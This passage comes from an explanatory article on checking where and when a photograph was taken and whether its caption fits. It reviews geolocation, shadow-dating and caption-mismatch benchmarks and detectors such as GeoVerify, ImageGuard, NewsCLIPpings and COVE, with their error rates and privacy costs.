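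Testing the claim directly avoids the conversion. The program already has the coordinates of the claimed place, and the model only has to output yes or no. A person would look for the photograph's features in street images of the claimed place. Zhang and Wang mention a Baidu Maps system that does something similar for shops by matching photographs of their signs with an archive. General-purpose models usually have only the photograph and whatever they learned about the place in training.

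### One street away

Zhang and Wang published their test of such decisions, called GeoVerify, in September 2026. It is one of two tasks in GeoContext, a collection of street photographs from the centres of 30 cities popular with tourists. The photographs came from Mapillary, which records where each one was taken. GeoVerify uses 100 photographs from 90 sites near places such as museums, churches, markets and bridges. Zhang and Wang excluded the most famous landmarks, and a person removed pictures in which nothing could identify the location.

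Each photograph came with a claim that it was taken within 150 metres of a named place, roughly the distance ride-hailing and delivery companies use to decide that a driver has arrived. When the claim was false, the named place was in one of five distance bands, from 150–300 metres to 3–6 km away. Where possible, the false place was about as common a reference point in the city as the true one, so that a model couldn't reject it just for being obscure. The model received the photograph and the place name, without a city or a map, and had to answer yes or no and give its confidence from 0 to 1.

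Five models gave 6,270 usable answers. Simple accuracy would be a poor way to compare them, because a model that always answered no would get every false claim right. Zhang and Wang used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of true claims that a model accepts, and F the share of false claims that it accepts:

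- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If d′ is 0, the model accepts true and false claims equally often, so it can't tell them apart. A higher d′ means it separates them better. The criterion c is negative if the model tends to answer yes and positive if it tends to answer no.

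Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best d′ in the nearest band, 0.68, with a c of −1.14. Solving the two equations for F gives z(F) = −c − d′/2 = 1.14 − 0.34 = 0.80. About 79% of a bell curve lies below 0.80, so the model accepted about 79% of the claims that were wrong by a street or so. The same calculation for H gives 1.14 + 0.34 = 1.48, which means it accepted about 93% of the true claims. The nearest-band acceptance rates below come from this calculation, and the other figures are Zhang and Wang's.

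| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted, 150–300 m | d′, 150–300 m | d′, 3–6 km | False acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 79% | 0.68 | 2.36 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 35% | 0.32 | 1.95 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 26% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 61% | 0.24 | 1.07 | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 72% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 65.0% |

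No model reached a d′ of 1 in the nearest band, and even that would be a modest score. A model with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting claims would accept 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. Gemini's acceptance of a claim is weak evidence at this distance. If 100 of 1,000 claims were wrong by a street, Gemini would accept about 842 of the 900 true claims and 79 of the false ones. The share of true claims would rise from 90% before the check to about 91% among those accepted.

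The models did better when the false location was farther from the true one, but they differed in how they traded off accepting false claims against rejecting true ones. At 3–6 km, the same calculation gives a false acceptance rate of about 19% for Gemini and 2% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 would be safer for someone who mainly wants to keep out false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. GeoVerify offered no "can't tell" option, so some "no" answers may reflect uncertainty, and a real checker could have passed those cases to a person.

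Confidence scores were little help in finding the mistakes. Across all five models, 83.8% of false acceptances came with a confidence of at least 0.8. That share ranged from 9.8% for Opus 5 to 100% for the smaller Qwen model, which had 177 false acceptances. Rejecting answers with a confidence below 0.8 would remove most of Opus 5's false acceptances, along with some correct answers, but none of the smaller Qwen model's false acceptances.

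Some errors in the nearest band are less serious than they sound. The program measures from the camera to a single point for each place, so saying that a picture was taken in a large park could count as a false claim if the camera was at the park's edge, even though most people would accept it. A church 200 metres down the road may also be clearly visible, and the model then has to judge its distance from one photograph. Zhang and Wang decided in advance that a clear result would need a pooled d′ below 0.5 in the nearest band and above 1.5 in the farthest. The figures were 0.33 and 1.20, so the pooled result is inconclusive by their rule, which they attribute to the large differences between models.

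Many false captions are wrong by far more than a street, and the results for these larger errors are more encouraging. As a control, the researchers kept the claimed place but swapped in a photograph from another continent. Four of the models accepted between 0% and 3.5% of these claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 18.1%, which suggests that it often made little use of the picture. A model that performed like the other four would probably catch a caption that placed an ordinary European street in Asia. False captions in real use are likely to be harder to catch, since people usually pick a picture that suits the caption.

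### When the user supplies a hint

People who ask about a photograph often mention where they think it was taken. GeoContext's other task, GeoHint, measured how this affects the answer. The same five models had to name the location of photographs from 109 sites, with or without the sentence "I took this photo near" followed by a place. The hint was always true but imprecise, as the place was between 0.5 and 6 km away.

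The models repeated the hint as their answer about a quarter of the time, and its quality made very little difference. They repeated it in 27.4% of answers when the place was 0.5–1.5 km away and in 24.6% when it was 3–6 km away. They repeated places that everyone uses to give directions 24.4% of the time, and places that almost nobody uses 22.9% of the time. Zhang and Wang are right to judge these two results differently, because the models couldn't determine how far away the place was but could have inferred from its name whether people use it to give directions. Repeating the hint also caused larger errors as the distance grew. Moving the place from 0.5 to 6 km away made the typical error 2.8 times as large.

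Wrong hints misled the models more when the photograph showed less about where it was taken. The researchers called a site legible if the models could usually place its photographs within 1 km without a hint. At the 65 sites that weren't legible, the typical answer was as far from the truth as the hint was (for hints up to 3 km away), as it would be if the model had simply repeated the hint. At the 44 legible sites, the error was between a quarter and two-thirds of the hint's distance. The answer format probably encouraged models to repeat the hint, because it required the name of a building and didn't allow "unknown". When the researchers allowed "unknown", 43.6% of answers named no building.

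They also tried two remedies. One was to warn the model that the user's location might be inaccurate and tell it to rely mainly on the image. The models then repeated the hint less often at both kinds of site, but accuracy improved only at the legible ones, from 55.2% to 59.2%. At the others, where the models had little else to go on, it went from 22.6% to 23.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The warning also made answers a little vaguer, and fewer were precise enough to identify a building.

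The other remedy was a checklist based on the clues that the GeoGuessr experts had used. Before answering, three of the models had to describe the infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain, or write "not visible". They filled it in almost every time, but their accuracy barely changed. It stayed at 22.2% at the illegible sites and rose from 51.2% to 52.2% at the legible ones. None of the models wrote "not visible" for architecture. The checklist organised the details they had already detected and evidently didn't help them detect more.

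A false hint can do more harm than an imprecise one. When Zhang and colleagues wrote incorrect place names on photographs, o3's accuracy at identifying the country fell from 50% to 39%, and its "unknown" answers fell from 33% to 15%. The share of wrong answers must therefore have risen from about 17% to 46%. A checker would face much the same problem with a picture that has a false caption written across it. If a model reads "Nakuru" on a picture and then answers Nakuru, its answer adds nothing to the caption. It is better to hide the caption before asking the model for a guess.

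### Where street imagery runs out

Both people and programs need pictures of the place to compare with the photograph. Zhang and Wang describe Mapillary's coverage as dense in Western Europe and North America but thin where the law restricts street photography or few volunteers live. Mainland China is the largest gap. Wikidata, which supplied the names and coordinates for their test, is biased towards places with entries in English. GeoRC is similarly limited because its scenes come from Google Street View.

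The reported results therefore apply to places where photographs are easier to locate, and GeoContext covers only dense, walkable city centres. Fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan, whose cases make up the 5Pils collection, may well have less material to compare a picture with. Models probably have less to draw on there too, if their training pictures are distributed in the same way.

Satellite images can fill some of the gaps, and the EBU suggests them for areas that are hard to reach. They can confirm a river bend or the shape of a roof but not a shop sign. Street images also go out of date. If a shop has changed its name since the last camera car passed, a program may report a mismatch even though the caption is true. The program should record the date of every comparison image and abstain when it has no images of a place.

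### The privacy cost

A tool that can check where a protest took place can also find someone's home. Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper to warn about this, because an agent like theirs lets people with no training work out where strangers' holiday and family pictures were taken. On 500 recent photographs from six Californian cities, the models they tested usually named the right city less than 24% of the time. But a stalker may already know the city and need only the street, and can try many pictures of the same person.

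Removing Exif data offers little protection against this kind of search, because the models work from what the picture shows. In the GEO-Detective tests, altering the location data barely changed o3's results. A visible notice prohibiting geolocation worked much better, raising the share of "unknown" answers from 33% to 94% for o3 and from 21% to 84% for the agent. The notice protects only against models that follow it, and it gives people who spread false captions an easy way to block a check.

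The EBU tells journalists not to reveal the location of private individuals or victims just because they can find it, and not to upload sensitive material from sources to public AI models. A person can make that judgement one picture at a time. An automated check run on every photograph would locate thousands of people who had nothing to do with a news story, and might send their pictures to a search engine.

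Checking whether a photograph was taken where its caption says is less intrusive than searching for an unknown location. If a caption names a public square, a program can answer yes, no or can't tell, without proposing a different address. It can also skip pictures whose captions make no claim about a place. Another verifier needs the coordinates and comparison images to repeat the check, but anyone else who obtained them could use them to find the person in the picture. For photographs of private people, the full evidence record should be open only to those who have to review the verdict.

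## Checking when a photograph was taken

Few photographs contain evidence of an exact date. Verifiers usually work out the earliest and latest possible dates for the picture, then check whether the date in the caption falls between them. If it doesn't, the caption is wrong. The weather or shadows in the picture may also rule out a date within that range.

### Earliest and latest possible dates

The first known upload gives the latest possible date, and things in the scene give the earliest. A photograph showing an iPhone 17, for example, can't be older than September 2025, when Apple released the phone. Buildings, posters and football shirts work the same way if the verifier can find out when they first appeared. *A Matter of Time* (2025) examines whether the embeddings of vision-language models contain this kind of knowledge about dates. It looks for dates only to within a reasonable margin,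 which would help an archivist more than someone checking last month's news.

Knowing the earliest date a picture could have been taken can only refute a caption that dates it too early, but many false captions present an old picture as a new one. *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation* (Padilha, Salem and colleagues, 2021) mentions "Fishwrap", a campaign that spread fear by recirculating old news of terror attacks. If a picture from 2023 is captioned as 2026, everything in it existed by the claimed date, so the verifier needs to find something that had disappeared by then, such as a demolished building or an old shop sign. If a satellite image from March shows a building and one from June shows rubble, a photograph of the intact building must be older than the June image.

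The faces in a photograph can indicate roughly what year it was taken. The method in *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) adds each identified person's apparent age to their year of birth and combines the results. Someone born in 1960 who looks 45 suggests a date around 2005. But the program has to identify the person correctly, and apparent age is too imprecise to distinguish photographs of an annual march taken one year apart.

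*Fact-Checking at Scale* (2025) describes a program that dates a picture from its metadata, a vision-language model and reverse image search. The program returns a date, a source page and a confidence score. The score measures how well the metadata agree with the text of the page, so a page that repeats a false date could score highly.

### Comparing the picture with weather records

On First Draft's chart, a picture gets a middling grade if its weather and shadows match the time, date and place the source gave. A picture gets the next grade up if someone posted it shortly after the event and its details match other eyewitness reports.

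A weather match is at most moderate evidence of when a photograph was taken, because many days have the same weather. If it rains on one day in three, a picture of a wet street could have been taken on any of about 120 days in a year. A mismatch is more informative. Deep snow in the picture would refute a caption that dates it to a week when the nearest weather station recorded 25°C. But showers are local, so a dry reading at an airport 20 km away shouldn't count against the claimed date of a picture of a wet street.

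Padilha and colleagues describe an earlier system, by Chen and others, that automates this comparison. It estimates the temperature, humidity, weather and height of the sun from a picture and compares them with records for the claimed date. Padilha and colleagues caution that historical weather data may not be available for most locations.

### What a shadow shows

The sun's position has two parts: its elevation, or angle above the horizon, and its bearing, or compass direction. On level ground, a vertical object and its shadow form two sides of a right-angled triangle, so:

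- tan(elevation) = height of the object ÷ length of the shadow

The shadow points directly away from the sun, which gives the bearing.

Suppose a photograph of a London street shows a 2-metre post with a 2-metre shadow pointing due north. The tangent is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so the sun is 45° above the horizon, due south. Li, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection*, give the astronomical formulas that link this position to a date. When the sun is due south in London, they reduce to:

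- elevation = 90° − latitude + declination
- declination = −23.44° × cos(360° × (N + 10) ÷ 365)

Declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead, and N is the number of days since 1 January. London's latitude is 51.5°, so the declination must be 6.5°. The sun reaches that declination around 8 April on its way north and again around 5 September on its way back. Every declination occurs on two dates a year, except the extremes at the June and December solstices, which occur only once. The cycle repeats every year, so you can't determine the year from a shadow.

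Suppose the caption says 16 May 2026, the date of the Unite the Kingdom march. The declination that day is about 18.7°, so the sun is at 57° when it is due south. The post's shadow would be only 1.3 metres long, so the caption is wrong. The shadow would fit a caption of 5 September, but it would fit 8 April and the same dates in other years equally well. Allowing for an error of 5° in the elevation widens each date to a window of about four weeks. A shadow can rule out most of the year, but it can't confirm a particular day.

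A shadow's direction matters as much as its length. On 16 May, the sun also reaches 45° at about 10:20 and 15:35, so a verifier who didn't know the direction couldn't reject that date. A verifier who has identified the street can usually get the direction from a map. SunCalc, an online map that the EBU recommends, shows the sun's position and the resulting shadow for any place and time, so verifiers don't have to calculate them by hand.

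### A program that uses one shadow

ImageGuard, the program that Li and colleagues built, finds the sun's elevation from three points in a photograph: the top of a vertical object, its foot, and the tip of its shadow. Perspective distorts lengths in the image, so the program uses the camera's focal length and tilt to reconstruct the triangle these points form. To find the sun's bearing, it also needs the camera's compass direction, which a phone may have saved in the file.

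ImageGuard then calculates where the sun would have been at the claimed time and place. It rejects the claim if the sun's elevation estimated from the photograph differs from the calculated elevation by more than 5°, or if the combined difference in elevation and bearing exceeds 9.4°. As Zhang and Wang point out, this evidence doesn't depend on what the scene depicts. A picture that suits the caption can therefore still be rejected if its shadows don't fit the claimed time and place.

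The test used about 200 smartphone photographs from 16 cities in China, the United States and Japan. The researchers created false claims by randomly changing the time, date or latitude. ImageGuard rejected 91.5% of the false claims and accepted 92.5% of the true ones. The researchers chose the cutoffs using the same photographs, so the program would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Even at these rates, if 100 of 1,000 captions were false, it would reject about 92 false captions and 68 true ones.

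ImageGuard can't detect small changes to a photograph's claimed time, date or location. For a photograph taken in New York at noon on 21 June, it can detect a false time only if the error is at least 16 minutes. For one taken there at 9:00 on 21 December, the error must be at least 40 minutes. The smallest detectable change of date ranges from 13 days in March to 48 days in June, when the sun's path hardly changes from one day to the next. The program could detect a false location only if it was more than about 400 miles from New York, so a verifier may need to know only the region where the photographer was.

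Li and colleagues also examined a still from a video of an explosion, shared as footage of a blast in Xuzhou, China, on 15 June 2017. They didn't know the camera's direction, so they estimated its focal length, allowed for a tilt of up to 10° either way, and calculated only the sun's elevation. From the shadow, they got an elevation of 52–58°, but at the claimed time, 16:50, the sun would have been at 29.1°. The video actually came from Baoding, in April 2017.

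The check worked because the claim included a time of day. A caption that gave only the date would have passed, because the same formulas put the sun at 52–58° in Xuzhou between about 14:30 and 15:00 that day, and also in mid-morning.

Several common conditions prevent this kind of test or make it less reliable:

| Condition | Effect on the test | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, overcast or at night | There is no sun shadow to measure | Use objects, weather records or earlier copies |
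| Sloping ground | The elevation may be wrong by as much as the slope | Measure the slope at the location |
| A leaning post or person | The elevation may be wrong by as much as the lean | Use another object, such as the edge of a wall |
| Unknown camera direction | Morning and afternoon can look the same | Find the direction of the street on a map |
| Unknown region | There is no expected sun position to compare | Establish the location first |

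A 5° slope could use up the program's entire tolerance for elevation. Pictures on social media are also likely to be missing their metadata, including the camera's direction. ImageGuard is therefore better suited to original files, or to the few disputed pictures that a person has time to locate and measure.

### Judging the whole scene

A picture without a clear shadow may still have clues to the time in its light, sky and vegetation. Padilha and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether an outdoor scene fits a claimed hour and month. The network also receives the coordinates and a satellite image of the place, because a scene's expected appearance at a given time depends on its location. Snow in December, for example, is much more plausible in the northern hemisphere than in the southern.

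Half of the test claims were false, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best earlier method reached 59.0%, and the new network reached 81.1%. But the training and test pictures shared some cameras and locations, and about a third of the collection came from 50 fixed webcams. When the researchers used different cameras for training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.9%, which is a better guide to how the network would handle a viral picture from an unknown phone.

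The network also depends heavily on the location. Moving the coordinates by one degree, or up to about 110 km, reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 66.3%, mostly because the network rejected true timestamps. Training it with deliberately inaccurate coordinates raised accuracy with shifted coordinates to 75.9%, but lowered accuracy with exact coordinates to the same figure.

Large errors in the timestamp were much easier to catch than small ones. The network detected fewer than 20% of changes of a single hour or month, but more than 75% of changes of at least six hours or three months. It had trouble telling apart pictures taken at different times between 21:00 and 4:00. Automatic exposure on phones also hides differences in daylight by making dark scenes brighter and bright ones darker.

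*GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that estimates the month and hour a photograph was taken without being given the location. On images from webcams not used in training, its average errors were 1.40 months and 2.72 hours. Random guesses would be wrong by about three months and six hours, since both scales are circular and December is next to January. An error of nearly three hours is still too large to check most claims about the time of day. Like the network that Padilha and colleagues built, GT-Loc ignores the year, so neither can detect a photograph of last summer's protest that someone presents as this summer's.

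### Asking multimodal models for a date

Multimodal models can estimate the year, season and time of day a photograph was taken. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on season and time of day using 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, mostly without landmarks or readable text. It gave the same task to undergraduates and to geology and geography graduates, whom it calls experts. The table shows the best result any model achieved on each question.

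| Question | Best model | Undergraduates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 65.8% | 68.9% | 86.6% |
| Month | 48.2% | 28.4% | 46.1% |
| Time of day, within one hour | 33.7% | 41.9% | 57.9% |
| Average error in time of day | 3 h 36 min | 2 h 41 min | 1 h 36 min |

The best model slightly outperformed the experts at identifying the month, but no model came close to them on the time of day. Even when the sun or shadows were the main clue, GPT-5-mini's estimate was within an hour of the correct time in less than 25% of cases, so it probably wasn't working out the geometry.

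The models often gave round hours, and for night photographs they often gave common evening times such as 20:30. Some confused sunrise with sunset, which can produce an error of about 11 hours. Tall buildings also caused errors by hiding or distorting shadows, and one morning street scene in Turkey was identified as afternoon. The models were overconfident about these fine details. In about 16% of GPT-5-mini's answers, the clock time conflicted with the model's own description of the daylight, such as "morning" or "sunset". A program could catch these contradictions without analysing the picture, but it would miss answers that are consistent and wrong.

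Models did better on the year. In *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) asked models for the year of 1,028 photographs taken between 1952 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the exact year for 55.6% and was off by 1.9 years on average, while GPT-5.2 got 41.0% right and was off by 3.6 years. Many of the pictures showed well-known events, such as World Cups and major earthquakes, which a model could sometimes recognise, so a picture of an unfamiliar flood would probably be harder to date. On the other hand, the researchers removed pictures that showed the year, and a visible year would be one of the best clues in a real check.

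The researchers also found that models treat black-and-white pictures as older. When asked which of two colour photographs was taken earlier, GPT-5.2 was right 77.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 56.8% when they removed the colour from the newer picture. Someone could use the same trick to pass off a recent photograph as a historical one.

Knowing the place helps much less with the year than with the hour or month. In *GTPred*, Li, Chen and Wang (2026) tested 15 models on 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years, and found that knowing the location helped the models little in dating the photographs and sometimes made their answers worse. This is plausible because cars and clothes often indicate roughly the same period in many countries, while the position of the sun depends on latitude. The models in all three tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

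The EBU suggests asking a model for the direction of the main shadow and the elevation of the sun, then having a person check the result in SunCalc. A program could do this check if the model marked the top and foot of a post and the tip of its shadow. A reviewer could see whether the points were placed correctly, which is much easier than judging a model's unexplained claim that the picture was taken at 15:00.

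## Comparing a caption with what is known about the image

After finding a photograph's source, location and date, a verifier still has to compare them with the caption. Researchers have built two kinds of program for this step. Pair-only detectors judge whether the image and caption fit together, using nothing else. Evidence-based detectors first collect outside material, mostly through reverse image search, and compare the caption with that as well. For the hotel picture, a pair-only detector can judge little more than whether the towers look like something called "Tower One Hotel, Nakuru", while an evidence-based one may have found a page that identifies them as the Marina Bay Sands.

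Evidence-based detectors have scored above 90% on the field's standard test, but some of them did hardly better than guessing on cases from fact-checkers' files. This is largely because the standard test consists of artificial cases.

### False pairs made from news photographs

A detector needs thousands of examples to learn from, more than fact-checkers have published in a usable form. For *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) generated examples automatically from captioned photographs published by the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. To make a false pair, their program keeps a genuine caption and replaces its photograph with a genuine one from another story, so only the combination is false.

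Random swaps would be too easy. When the alternatives were random, the embedding model CLIP picked the right photograph out of five for 97% of captions. The program therefore looks for a photograph that suits the caption, in one of four ways:

| What the program matches | Caption about | Substitute photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The caption with other photographs | The Fukushima nuclear plant after the tsunami | Flooding in New York |
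| The caption with other captions | Angela Merkel | A woman named Ingeborg Berggreen-Merkel |
| The person | Angela Merkel | Merkel at a different event |
| The type of scene | The Fukushima nuclear plant after the tsunami | A highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile |

The two stories must be at least 30 days apart, and their captions can't share any names unless the program is matching a person. These rules reduce the risk of making a pair that happens to be true. The version most researchers use has 85,360 pairs, half of them false. Each caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a substitute, so a program that reads only the captions can't exceed 50% accuracy.

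The false pairs are convincing. Luo and colleagues asked five crowd workers to judge each of 200 pairs without a search engine. On average the workers accepted 96% of the true pairs but caught only 35% of the false ones.

### Detectors that measure similarity

Later detectors added web evidence and reached about 90% on NewsCLIPpings. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) investigated what such detectors rely on. For each photograph and caption, they took the closest web image from a search for the caption and the closest web text from a search for the photograph. They then computed the embedding similarity for all six pairings of the photograph, the caption and these two results. Simple classifiers given only these six similarities scored about 90%, matching the best earlier system. One of them still did well after training on 710 examples, 1% of the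 usual number.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built AITR, a larger neural network that combines the six numbers with the embeddings themselves. It reached 93.3%, a record at the time.

None of the six numbers measures whether a caption is true. They work on NewsCLIPpings because its photographs come from four prominent news sites, so a search for a genuine pair often returns the original article, with the same picture and nearly the same words. The median similarity between the photograph and the closest web image was 0.91 for genuine pairs and 0.69 for false ones. Even without web evidence, the similarity between photograph and caption gave 81% accuracy, because a substitute photograph usually matches the caption slightly less well than the original.

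A false caption written for a particular photograph doesn't produce this kind of mismatch. VERITE contains 1,000 image-caption pairs from fact-checks. Of these, 338 are true, 324 have a true caption with the wrong photograph, as in NewsCLIPpings, and 338 have a caption that makes a false statement about the photograph, such as a wrong date, person or event. AITR separated the true pairs from those with the wrong photograph with 81.0% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 51.8% when separating true pairs from those with false captions, and it detected only 13% of the false captions.

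In VERITE, the web text was also more similar to the false statements (median 0.46) than to the true captions (0.32), the reverse of the pattern in NewsCLIPpings. This is probably because the pages found with a viral picture repeat or debunk its false caption. AITR might still help a picture editor who has accidentally attached the wrong photograph to a story, a mistake similar to those NewsCLIPpings imitates.

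### What fact-checkers found about real pictures

5Pils, the collection used earlier to test reverse image search, is built from real cases and records the history of each picture as fact-checkers established it. For example, one picture circulated as a scene from the civil war in northern Ethiopia. According to 5Pils, it shows a joint exercise by American and Ethiopian troops at the Hurso Training Center, and the newspaper *Addis Standard* published it on 16 August 2019.

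Tonglet and colleagues had GPT-4 extract these answers from the fact-checkers' articles. Three students compared the answers for 50 pictures with the articles, and a majority of the students judged 94% to 100% of the answers correct, depending on the question. A system that tries to recover the same facts is not allowed to use pages published after the fact-check or articles by other fact-checkers. Under these rules, the best version of the first system found the exact date for 7.6% of the pictures and the right year for 19.8%.

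5Pils-OOC, the test set of 624 real images with one false and one accurate caption each, comes from this collection. GPT-4 wrote each accurate caption, a sentence of at most 30 words, from the motive for taking the picture and the date, the place or both. Half of the captions are false, so guessing scores 50%.

### COVE's six steps

COVE, which Tonglet and colleagues tested on this set, recovers the context of a picture before it judges the caption. For the hotel picture, it might work like this:

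1. **Search the web.** COVE runs a reverse image search on the picture and a separate image search for the words of the caption. It keeps the captions of web images that are similar enough to the picture.
2. **Look for Wikipedia entries.** It takes names from the caption and the five closest matches from an index of six million entries, then keeps those whose name or photographs resemble the picture. This step could find the Marina Bay Sands even if the web search failed.
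3. **Describe the picture.** A small multimodal model describes the whole scene, the people and any objects that another program has detected.
4. **Predict the context.** The language model Llama 3 reads all this evidence and answers one question for each of the seven context items. It can answer "unknown".
5. **Fill the gaps.** If the date or place is missing, Llama 3 writes up to three questions that might help and answers them from Wikipedia. If it knew that the picture showed the resort's opening, it could ask when that took place.
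6. **Judge the caption.** Llama 3 compares the caption with the completed context, without seeing the picture. Here the context would place the building in Singapore and the caption would place it in Nakuru.

COVE accepts some captions before the last step. It does this if the caption exactly matches one from the reverse image search, or if a search for the caption's words returns a nearly identical picture. Either rule could confirm the false caption of a viral post. Tonglet and colleagues examined 200 results from 5Pils-OOC and traced no errors to these rules, so such errors may be rare in practice.

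The last step must also produce a verdict. Llama 3 can answer that the caption's accuracy is unknown, but COVE replaces that answer with the label it predicts most often. A checker that passed such cases to a person would need to keep the "unknown" answer.

### From news photographs to real cases

Tonglet and colleagues compared COVE with several earlier detectors, including AITR and SNIFFER, which uses a multimodal model to look for inconsistencies. The last two columns of the table cover 5Pils-OOC.

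| Detector | Accuracy, NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy, 5Pils-OOC | True captions accepted | False captions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 86.4% | 26.1% |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% | 33.0% | 83.3% |
| COVE with Llama 3, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

The ranking on NewsCLIPpings is reversed on 5Pils-OOC, so a high score on the artificial set does not show which detector to use. AITR let through three out of four false captions. COVE caught most of them but also rejected two out of three true ones. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 captions were false, COVE would reject 83 false captions and 603 true ones.

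Part of the difference is that COVE rejects captions more readily. The measure d′, which separates that tendency from the ability to tell true captions from false ones, is 0.53 for COVE, 0.46 for SNIFFER and 0.18 for AITR. All three scores are low. By comparison, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.68 on places only a street or so apart.

### Recovering the context and using it

When Llama 3 received the true context instead of COVE's predictions, its accuracy on 5Pils-OOC rose from 58.2% to 95.9%. Comparing a caption with the facts therefore seems much easier than finding them.

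The 95.9% is inflated, however, because GPT-4 wrote the accurate captions from the same facts that Llama 3 received as the true context. Accepting 99.7% of them is little more than recognising a paraphrase. The 92.1% for false captions is better evidence, since people wrote those to go with the pictures. But the facts came from the articles that debunked these captions, so the facts probably include the detail that contradicts each one. The set also doesn't test true captions that mention something none of the seven items covers, as real ones might.

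COVE's errors support the same conclusion, and this evidence depends less on the GPT-4 captions. In the sample from 5Pils-OOC, 57% of the errors came from wrong context items and 37% from missing ones. Only about 1% came from faulty reasoning when the context was correct and sufficient. A third of the errors came from irrelevant Wikipedia entries. This problem was especially common for African and South Asian scenes and did not occur in the NewsCLIPpings sample.

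The scores for individual context items fell sharply too. Tonglet and colleagues scored dates and places by how far off they were:

- date score = 1 ÷ (1 + error in years)
- place score = 1 ÷ (1 + error in thousands of kilometres)

A date that is off by one year scores 0.5, and one that is off by three years scores 0.25. On a scale of 0 to 100, COVE averaged 41.5 for dates on NewsCLIPpings and 7.0 on 5Pils-OOC. For places, it averaged 51.6 and 28.9. The date score on 5Pils-OOC is low partly because the researchers gave COVE only the titles of the web pages and left out the publication dates, which a verifier would look at first. They did this to keep the comparison with other detectors fair.

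Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025), in *M4FC*, repeated the experiment on a larger collection from 22 fact-checking organisations. They used English claims with the fact-checkers' own verdicts, so GPT-4 hadn't written the true ones to match the context. Most of the claims were false, which means that 50% is not the score to beat here. GPT-4o mini judged each claim with different kinds of help:

| What GPT-4o mini received | Accuracy |
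|---|---|
| The image and the claim | 60.9% |
| The same, with the context it had predicted | 62.6% |
| The same, with the reverse image search results | 68.8% |
| The same, with the true context | 84.9% |

The true context again made by far the largest difference, but the predicted context was less useful than the search results it came from. In COVE's tests on news photographs, the predicted context was more useful, and giving Llama 3 the raw evidence cut the share of false captions it caught from 89.8% to 60.7%. Geng and colleagues suspect that the search results for real cases don't contain enough to fill in most context items. If so, a wrong date in a summary may do more harm than a vague page that the model can discount, and it seems safer to give the model both the predicted context and the search results.

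A system can also use evidence without filling in a list of context items. DEFAME, which gathers evidence with several tools and goes straight to a verdict, scored 81.2% on the same claims without the true context. COVE did no better than most general-purpose models at predicting the context in M4FC, and worse than all of them on source and date. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may recover far more of the context.

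A recovered context is still more useful than a bare verdict when the same picture returns with a new caption, because people can check the new caption against it. Tonglet and colleagues showed six students 30 news pictures, each with an old false caption and three new captions to judge. Three students got 34% right on their own and 86% after reading COVE's context. The other three went from 39% to 60% with SNIFFER's explanations, which often covered only what was wrong with the old caption. The researchers chose pictures for which COVE had predicted at least six of the seven context items, so the context would help less with pictures for which COVE predicted only a few.

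### New attempts at judging the pair alone

Papadopoulos and colleagues advised researchers to stop relying on artificial pairs alone, and some have done so. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a study of rumour detection from October, still uses NewsCLIPpings but also tests on VERITE and on XFacta, a set of 2,400 true and false posts. *Latent Reconstruction from Generated Data for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2025) tries to improve the training examples instead. It uses a multimodal model to rewrite true captions into false ones, which is closer to what people do than swapping photographs is. Of the four models tested, only one consistently wrote realistic falsehoods. The others tended to describe the picture or rephrase the true caption.

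*UNMATCH* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) returned to pair-only detection with a finer measure of similarity. A single score for the whole pair can be high even if nothing in the picture supports one of the caption's words. UNMATCH divides the picture into patches and finds the best-matching patch for each word, then the best-matching word for each patch. It summarises both sets of matches by their average, their weakest quarter and the shares that pass two fixed thresholds. It repeats this with larger patches and gives the results to a small classifier, along with embeddings of the whole picture and caption.

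The test used 838 pairs from the American fact-checking site Snopes, 641 of them false. Because of that imbalance, balanced accuracy is the fairest measure. It averages the percentage of true claims and the percentage of false claims that a program classifies correctly. UNMATCH scored 71.1%, compared with 60.3% for a classifier that used only the claims. A version without the word and patch matches still scored 69.3%, so most of the gain came from the overall embeddings.

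To see whether UNMATCH used the pictures, the researchers swapped the images of true pairs. Its average estimate of the probability that a pair was false rose from 39% to 61%. So it does respond to the wrong picture, but a swapped image, as in NewsCLIPpings, is the easier kind of error. The word "Nakuru" may have no clear match in the hotel picture, but a correct place name wouldn't either if the model didn't recognise the building. Li and colleagues therefore present UNMATCH as a complement to systems that search for evidence. It could help decide which pairs to search for first.

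### Outside English and Western news

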